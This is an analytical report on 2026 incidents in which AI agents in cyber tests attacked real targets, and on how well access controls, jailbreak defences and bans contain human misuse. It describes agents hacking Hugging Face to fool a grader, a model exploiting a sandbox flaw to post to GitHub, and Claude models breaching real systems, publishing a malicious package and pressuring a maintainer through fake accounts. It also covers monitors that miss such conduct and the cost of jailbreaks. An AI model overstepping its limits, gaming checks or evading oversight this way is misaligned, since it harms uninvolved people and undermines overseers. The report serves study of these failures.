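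McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, blamed the sandboxes. He called the Hugging Face break-in "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and concluded from it and Anthropic's incidents that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. A month later, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers doubted whether better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable.

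Unauthorized behavior can come partly from the model and partly from its test environment. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence about autonomous misbehavior into means, motive and opportunity, and expect harm only where all three are present. "Motive" here covers any tendency that training has left in a model, whether or not the model has a mind. Hardly anyone disputes that the models had the means or that leaky tests gave them the opportunity, so the disagreement is about motive. Researchers can test for motive by comparing different models in the same environment or the same model in different environments, and in 2026 they did both.

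### What the agents were looking for at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's first guesses implied the motives of an ordinary attacker. OpenAI first thought its agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were trying to learn how the grading program worked.

Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its secret strings, so any of them could produce the right one without breaking into anything. But they had inferred from the paper describing ExploitGym that the grader would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the string. They spent days trying to fool this check, which, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built. Some tried to replace the target program with one they could break, and others tried to tamper with the records of their own work or with the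 grader. Agents that had already seen the string called themselves "poisoned", and some warned newcomers not to look at it.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. OpenAI first said that the agents didn't have an answer and went to steal one. The investigators said that the agents already had the answer and broke into the company to find out how to look honest. In its later technical report, OpenAI largely agreed with the investigators. SC Media UK called the operation "reward hacking", the usual term for getting a good score without doing the task.

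The test conditions clearly contributed. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task, which ExploitGym was not meant to include. The customer safeguards were also off. But an agent that can't pass a test could instead report that the test is broken. The LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* includes the reasoning of an agent that declined to take part because it considered another agent's uploads to Hugging Face malicious. It faced the same test, so the test did not make the attack inevitable, though hundreds of other agents joined in.

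OpenAI had already seen a persistent model get around a sandbox in a test unrelated to hacking. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had it attempt the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest rules asked for a submission on GitHub, which the sandbox blocked. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step.

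The conflicting instructions and the sandbox were the same for every model, so the difference came from the model. Part of it was persistence, which OpenAI had been training for. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the problem. The company paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. It then restored limited access and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention since. OpenAI published this on July 20, the day its security staff linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The improvements may well have worked where OpenAI applied them, but the agents in the July attack had been running in a different test with some safeguards off.

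### Anthropic's two judgments

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 past runs of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organizations. It later found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. A much wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Anthropic also had not specified which systems were off limits.

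In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. The model tried to abandon the task seven more times, and between attempts it found a machine belonging to an unrelated party and took administrator control of it.

Opus 4.7 failed to find what it needed on its practice target, came across a real company with nearly the same name, and attacked the company, downloading user records and deleting an account. An internal research model lost its target machine when the test system shut it down on schedule. The model searched for the machine and broke into neighboring machines.

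Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where most Python programmers get software. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it about an hour later. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that Claude then used to enter the company's database.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) judged the three incidents then known "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model through a test. The company was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three models, stopped once it recognized a real company.

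Anthropic withdrew much of this in September. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and it now blamed two forms of misalignment as well as the misconfiguration. The first was what it called biased reasoning, in which Claude reads evidence selectively. The second was recklessness, in which Claude keeps working on its task even when that could do harm.

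Researchers found evidence of biased reasoning by giving fresh copies of Mythos 5 single outputs from the incident, without the rest of the session, and asking whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be real, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly labeled about 1 percent as real at the time. The model could recognize evidence that the system was real, but during the incident it was already committed to a plan that depended on that evidence being fake.

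Researchers then replayed the session from the point where Mythos 5 was about to settle on that plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45 percent. Telling the model outright that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using PyPI, although in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated substitute. When researchers reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped in 90 percent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent if it had taken three more steps after reading it.

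It is harder to establish whether Mythos 5 actually believed it was in a simulation. When researchers described a question as a private note that the model's operators would not read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13 to 27 percent. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words also found occasional signs that it was treating the environment as real while writing that it was not. Those tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic calls this part of the evidence weak.

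The reassurance from July did not last. When the research model was replayed from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

Other replays suggest that the test environment was more to blame. When researchers gave the research model a command that let it quit, without penalty, a task it couldn't finish, it used the command every time within four turns of losing its target. Opus 4.7 had assumed that it had permission to attack the real company. It went ahead in about 69 percent of unmodified replays, in 23 percent after a notice from the company's system that access was not permitted, and in none after its instructions prohibited doing so.

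So Opus 4.7 mostly needed clearer limits, while almost nothing short of an explicit order stopped Mythos 5. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* reported that Anthropic now conceded both a "failure of operational security" and imperfect alignment. Anthropic still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it found no sign that its models had coordinated, hidden their actions or pursued anything beyond the assigned task.

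A model's reasoning can also weaken the controls around it. The monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behavior.

### The UK tests

AISI deliberately connected the models to the internet for the tests it ran in late July, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) pointed out, so Anthropic cannot use the excuse that a misconfiguration misled its models in these tests. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

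In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which attacks people through software they trust. It submitted a malicious change to a stranger's open-source project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no real-world harm.

AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and said the test did not reflect how Mythos 5 is used commercially. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* noted that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, and without the safety classifiers built into the generally available Fable 5. The test was therefore closer to those customers' conditions than AISI's statement suggests.

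In November, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* how AISI replayed the attack with altered information. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the software periodically has it summarize its work and continue from the summary. The researchers could change the information available to the model by editing that summary.

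They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change and removed wording that misleadingly described real people and surroundings as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another program generated fake responses so that nothing could reach the outside world. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of editing. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

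After about four additions of evidence, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. It still continued the attack in every replay, even after all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, which reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 replays. They noted that such limits would normally come in the operator's instructions instead of a summary, but still found the three attacks concerning.

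Six of the seven models in this comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and slight or absent in the others.

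A developer that checks a model's judgment by asking it questions could get the right answers from a model that attacks anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's alignment training carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they would need to know more about the training to be sure.

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 bad arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers have such files. In another, it cited the project's match with the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching for that theme. Every bad argument they found favored continuing. Mythos 5 produced more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain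 them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", but add that the motive is probably just to finish the task.

All of these replays began partway through an attack the model had started. Anthropic's reminder experiment suggests that a model in that position is harder to stop than one starting fresh, so the replays probably overstate how often it would begin such an attack. The researchers also relied heavily on the models' own reasoning and answers, which are hard to verify.

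### One hundred simulated exercises

AISI's other experiment began earlier in the process. Its researchers generated 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a defined target and a summary of failed earlier attempts. Another model, Opus 5, simulated the environment. The researchers recorded how far each of eight models went, from investigating an uninvolved third party to trying to deliver malicious code to one. The table lists each company's models from older to newer.

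| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic: Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic: Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
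| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The rate fell with each Anthropic release after Mythos 5 and rose with each OpenAI release. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it hit an obstacle, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack to be out of bounds or harmful, but 300 runs can't rule out a small risk. If the runs were independent, a model that attacked 1 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of making no attacks in 300 runs.

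Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8 percent may be too low.

### Why the results clash

Anthropic ran its own replication, a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed decoys among the surrounding security systems to see whether a model would try to reach them instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of tests. Astra never tried to reach them, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

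AISI found the opposite about the same two models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported in September that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, completed an attack nobody asked for in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The November report's figures are similar.

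| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's replication | Mythos 5: about 80% | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
| AISI's 100 exercises | Mythos 5: 60% | Opus 5: 1%; Mythos 5.1: 0.3% |
| OpenAI's decoys | GPT-5.6 Sol: 56% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| AISI's 100 exercises | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7% | GPT-6 Astra: 32% |

OpenAI counted any attempt to reach a decoy close to the task, while AISI counted only runs in which a model completed a long series of steps against an outsider. This difference could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did so much worse on OpenAI's test. Anthropic's exercise had no permitted solution, which may be why Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved at least 30 times as often in it as in AISI's test.

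Astra left the nearby decoys alone but attempted the longer attack in about a third of AISI's runs, and counting methods can't easily explain that difference. OpenAI had put particular effort into training Astra to respect security restrictions, and it designed the decoy test around the Hugging Face break-in. Astra may have learned to avoid that failure without learning to respect security restrictions in general.

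The models may also be able to tell when they are being tested, and a model that recognizes an alignment test may behave better than usual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attacks in 30 percent of the runs in which it suspects nothing and never attacks when it suspects an alignment test. If it suspects a test in 2 percent of runs, researchers will measure an attack rate of about 29 percent. If a later version suspects a test in 90 percent of runs, they will measure 3 percent, although its behavior outside tests hasn't changed.

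Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2 percent of AISI's runs. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less but mentioned one much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't say whether the newer models were better aligned or just better at spotting the test. When OpenAI announced its decoy results, it gave no figure for how often Astra suspected a trap.

A model that thinks its environment is fake may instead behave worse than usual, because it expects nobody to get hurt. In 89 percent of AISI's runs, Astra correctly wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so its 32 percent rate may overstate how it would behave on the real internet. In Anthropic's replication, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about its 30 percent rate for that reason.

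A model's belief that it is in a simulation is a weak defense, because models are sometimes wrong about this. Mythos 5 believed it while uploading a package to the real PyPI. OpenAI found models claiming to be in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misbehavior in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. They add that Astra's attacks broke the limits of its task whether or not the environment was real.

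Independent investigators may settle some of this. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for a review of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR, but that review had not yet taken place when AISI published in November. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wants such reviews to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the misbehavior, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause. Anthropic searched its own training and found no single cause.

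### Recurrence, falling rates and a halt

Järviniemi and colleagues noted that by November, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all been involved in incidents with real targets. The test environments had failed in different ways. OpenAI's agents got out through a shared software store, Anthropic had left a connection open by mistake, and AISI had opened one deliberately. The behavior probably comes from something the models have in common, since it was similar in such different environments. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favors reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task, although they describe their evidence as indirect. If they are right, pausing development at one company would leave the problem in place at the others.

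But the environments were also similar, since most were hacking exercises with the safeguards off, and many gave the model no honest way to succeed. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave like this in ordinary use, when nobody has told them to attack anything. OpenAI's agents give less reason for confidence. One got around a sandbox to enter a contest, and in May some tested a university library's website for security flaws when they were only trying to fetch a photograph.

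Nobody knows how common such behavior is overall. Anthropic's first search found 6 bad runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI found 10 in 122, or about 1 in 12. These rates depend as much on how often a model had both internet access and a reason to use it as on the models. Lemieux and Abouzeid also caution that their record contains only departures that someone noticed and disclosed.

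The falling rates are an argument against a long halt. Anthropic's models improved within months because the company kept training. It found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training. If it had stopped training in July, it would have been left with Mythos 5, the worst performer in the group, though it could have withdrawn that model.

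That argument depends on the newer models behaving just as well when they don't suspect a test, which nobody has shown. It also fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, whose models got worse on AISI's exercises. Both companies learned what to test for from incidents they had failed to predict. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's.

Wider use can also offset a lower attack rate. The rate fell 200-fold, from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. If developers ran 200 times as many agents in the same circumstances, there would be as many attacks as before.

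On this evidence, a developer has good reason to hold back a model that behaves like Mythos 5 until a successor does better in a test that it doesn't recognize as a test. How long the delay lasts depends partly on how soon anyone can build such a test. AISI is still working on simulations realistic enough to use with Astra.

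## Can access controls contain people who misuse models?

If access controls can keep harmful help from the people who want it, misuse is a weak reason to halt development.

Developers combine several controls. The model may refuse a harmful request, and if it doesn't, a filter may block the request or the answer. The company may ban a customer whose account shows a suspicious pattern of activity. It can also check customers' identities and reserve a model's most dangerous abilities for a version available only to vetted users.

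### Refusals and retries

In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), other AI models wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts, with instructions to get past earlier GPT models. This made the requests unusually hard to refuse, but it also put the older model at a disadvantage, so the comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. To check that Astra had not simply memorized the attacks it was trained against, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model kept out of training. OpenAI ran the tests without its filters, so they measure only the models' own refusals.

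About 8.5 percent of attempts still got through, and an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.915ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success against Astra | Against GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 41% |
| 5 | 36% | 93% |
| 10 | 59% | 99.5% |
| 25 | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

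On these assumptions, an attacker needs about 12 attempts on average to get one harmful answer from Astra and between two and three to get one from GPT-5.6 Sol, too few in either case to deter attackers.

Real attempts are not independent. If the 8.5 percent comes from a few kinds of prompt that nearly always work, repeating a failed prompt won't help, but someone who finds one that works can reuse and share it. An attacker who learns from each refusal will also do better than the formula predicts. OpenAI tests for this with attackers that adjust their approach over a conversation, and counts the model as successful only if it gives no harmful help in any of n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

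Retrying is riskier for attackers if the developer monitors accounts and bans those that misuse the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each refused attempt has a 10 percent chance of getting the account closed. An attacker then has about a 48 percent chance of getting one harmful answer from Astra before losing the account. If the attack needs three such answers, the chance falls to 11 percent. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives 87 percent and 67 percent. Better refusals therefore help much more when the developer also bans accounts. But an attacker with 20 accounts would have about a 91 percent chance of completing the three-part attack on Astra, so refusals and bans work well only if accounts are hard to get.

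### What it costs to beat the filters

Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. For Astra, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology or hacking, then a slower reasoning model to block answers that break the rules. In higher-risk settings, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If the activity resembles the start of a harmful answer, the system holds back the text until a second check finishes.

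An attacker has to get past both the model and the filters, ideally with a universal jailbreak, which works on many forbidden requests without modification. OpenAI used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a high-end AI chip, for one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra. The search found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and OpenAI added defenses against them. Four outside firms, which had more insight into the safeguards than customers do, found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI still calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models".

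Independent testers have found large differences in how long it takes to jailbreak different models. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. According to UKTN (2025), the time AISI needed to develop a jailbreak had recently risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, although it could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

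In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measured how much it cost to jailbreak four AI models. Its researchers split known jailbreaks into their basic techniques, built software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 for one that worked in every field tested, or $24 for hacking alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was also jailbroken for under $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using their method would have to spend more than $14,000.

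Even $14,000 is trivial for a state or a criminal group that extorts millions. FAR.AI's estimates also assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. But the sum would probably stop a lone amateur, which makes it harder for people with bad intentions and little skill to do serious damage.

An amateur blocked by one model's controls may switch to Grok. FAR.AI argues that attackers try several models, so security depends heavily on the weakest ones they can access. If so, the good controls at OpenAI and Anthropic contain misuse of their own models but not misuse in general. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard made up entirely of defenses that some developers already use. A government that enforced such a standard could close much of the gap between developers without halting training.

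Better filters also block more legitimate work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a safeguarded version of Astra before its release. OpenAI reported that the model refused 82.9 percent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99 to 95.3 percent. In July, restrictions also kept Hugging Face from using the best American models to analyze a break-in at the company.

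### Bans and stolen accounts

Checking individual requests did not stop GTG-1002, whose operators split their attacks into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic detected the campaign because the activity went on for so long. Anthropic took ten days to trace the operation and ban the accounts, but it didn't say when the campaign started, so outsiders can't tell how long the group had operated before the first ban.

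The bans came too late for a few victims. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to some networks. Closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder who is already inside a network and no longer needs Claude.

Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for recognizing hacking, expanded its detection methods and began building systems to spot autonomous attacks earlier. It later studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to update its classifiers again. The bans show that Anthropic catches many attackers, but nobody knows how many it misses.

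Attackers kept using Claude in 2026, some of them through other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) attacked European political parties, media organizations and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions. The month-long operation used only stolen API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use a model.

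Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, used a key stolen from one victim for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A stolen key gives an attacker free computing time and makes the activity look like the victim's own. If the developer bans the account, the victim also loses access, and the attacker can switch to another stolen key. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers and did not break into Anthropic's systems.

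Another group, which Anthropic calls GTG-10007, operated from Hunan, China, and targeted about fifty organizations. Two of its members were undergraduates. The group had Claude search for flaws in security products around the clock, and one of its automated workflows identified more than a dozen possible flaws in a month that were previously unknown. Anthropic banned the accounts, but only after the group had stolen students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

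The controls held better around Anthropic's strongest models. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed. Apart from one case of illicit copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Fable 5 was on sale for only the last few months of the period and Anthropic could report only the misuse it detected.

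### Who gets the dangerous version

Identity checks make it harder to replace a banned account. Individual users have to verify their identity and turn on stronger account security to get Daybreak Blue, a version of Astra with fewer restrictions on defensive security work. OpenAI is also restricting access from places it considers high-risk.

Attackers can get around identity checks. The Russian-speaking criminal automated the creation of verified accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and separately tricked real people into completing identity checks and captured the results. An identity check also can't establish what someone intends to do. One of the Hunan students had interned at a Chinese security company and might have looked like a legitimate researcher.

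Tiered release limits the damage when a check fails, because ordinary accounts don't include the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 by invitation only. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all now put their most capable hacking configurations behind separate access tiers.

OpenAI has measured how much the tiers change what a user gets. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a demonstration exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real. Under Daybreak Blue it completed 92 percent. For authorized attack exercises, completion rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. But on a separate test of advanced, open-ended cyber requests, Astra completed only 3.5 percent even under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, an earlier model for vetted researchers,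 completed 95 percent of security requests, compared with 1.5 percent for the standard version, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).

These figures are the best evidence that a developer can sell a model widely while keeping most of its hacking ability from most customers. The vetted users then become targets. Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programs, and OpenAI's planning for Astra covers an attacker taking over a trusted user's account.

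### The lag behind closed models

All of these controls depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do about a dangerous model after release, from blocking individual users and limiting how often they can use it to withdrawing it, but notes that these restrictions are largely unenforceable for open models. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't ban them or recall the model. Trained refusals come with the weights, but they offer less protection. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of AISI's testing, reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

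Estimates from 2026 put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones overall. On cyber tasks, two leading Chinese open models were four to seven months behind. These comparisons rely on test scores, which can overstate how useful a model would be in a real attack. If the cyber estimate is right and the lag stays the same, between January and April 2027 an open model could match the hacking ability Astra had when it was released in September 2026. OpenAI's controls would then have delayed criminals' access to that ability by a few months.

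Failures of access control can shorten the lag. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a better model's answers, copying some of its ability without repeating all the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic had named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese labs it accuses of copying its models. Both companies publish open-weight models. The only case of misuse Anthropic found involving a Fable or Mythos model was also distillation.

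There is therefore a case for slowing AI development because of misuse. If criminals will have any new ability within months, whatever controls the developer places on its own customers, the only sure way to keep it from them is not to create it. This argument supports slowing down only before a model is trained, because pausing afterwards does nothing about what others have already learned to build.

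Whether a slowdown would work depends on how open developers make progress. Suppose closed developers are due to reach some dangerous ability in January and open developers in May. If the closed developers slow down by six months, they reach it in July. Open developers who mostly copy would get there in November, giving everyone six more months. But open developers who make their own progress would still get there in May, two months before the closed ones, and criminals would have the ability before any company had offered defenders a restricted version. The accusations of distillation suggest that open developers do some of both.

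A slowdown motivated by misuse would therefore need to include the developers of open models, several of whom are in China. A narrower option is to ban publishing the weights of models above some capability threshold. Developers could continue training, and the controls described above would keep working for longer. However, the ban would need much the same international agreement, and it wouldn't protect against theft of the weights.

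### What defenders can do with a few months

The main reply is that even a delay is valuable. OpenAI argues that capable models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Restricted access gives defenders a head start, and criminals can do much less harm with an ability they gain after everyone has fixed the relevant flaws.

There is some evidence that this works. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, which an attacker could have combined to escape the browser's sandbox. Google fixed the problem. OpenAI also had Astra write reports and patches for the unknown flaws it found in a browser and an operating system, and sent the findings to the maintainers. In tests by Irregular, a security company working for OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol,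 but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. But in OpenAI's own assessment, Astra escaped the hardened browser in only 29 hours, and needed another 12 to adapt the attack to the official version, which had more protections.

OpenAI had found GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, but warned that this advantage for defenders "may narrow" as models improved. Astra's work on the browser suggests that the advantage has already narrowed. Attackers are also using models to adapt to defenses. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected.

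A patch also protects only those who install it. Suppose half of the organizations still vulnerable to a flaw patch it each month. After four months about 6 percent are still exposed, and after seven months less than 1 percent. If only a quarter patch it each month, 32 percent are still exposed after four months and 13 percent after seven. A few months could be enough for browsers that update themselves, but not for hospitals and utilities that run old equipment.

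The reply is weakest for biological weapons. Nobody can patch the human immune system, and developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than the estimated lag. WDBO reported in September that Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and had restricted such research further in its latest models. Those restrictions would not apply to an open model of similar ability.

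OpenAI's highest danger level for biology covers a model that helps an expert create a new pathogen. Astra fell short of every threshold on the four tests the company now uses as indicators for that level, though OpenAI says the thresholds are hard to set. The case for slowing development because of misuse is strongest before a model reaches that level, while open developers still have no such model to copy.

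## What was stopped after each kind of event in 2026

GTG-1002 led to account bans and better detection but no training pause. In 2026 the US government cut off all customers' access to two models because of a suspected jailbreak, while OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their own training and testing after their models had broken out of tests. The type of event does not fully explain what was stopped, because OpenAI gave a second reason for its best-known pause and Anthropic's longest delay did not follow an incident.

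### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users after it received an export control order on June 12, 2026. The order cited national security and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the two models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic presumably shut off access for everyone because it couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign nationals. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the order as unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

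The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, but Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of it. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic watched a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak, and that nobody had told it of a jailbreak that led to harm. This is Anthropic's side of a dispute, and the government may have known more than it told the company.

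Anthropic complied but objected to the standard behind the order. It argued that nobody can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, so developers should aim to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and use monitoring to catch people who succeed at them. If one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, Anthropic wrote, the standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at every frontier company. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

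The comparison with other companies' models supports Anthropic. When AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a much broader failure, OpenAI updated its safeguards. A ban based on nationality was also poorly suited to the reported concern, since an American could use the same jailbreak. Excluding foreign employees may also have removed some of the people best able to fix it.

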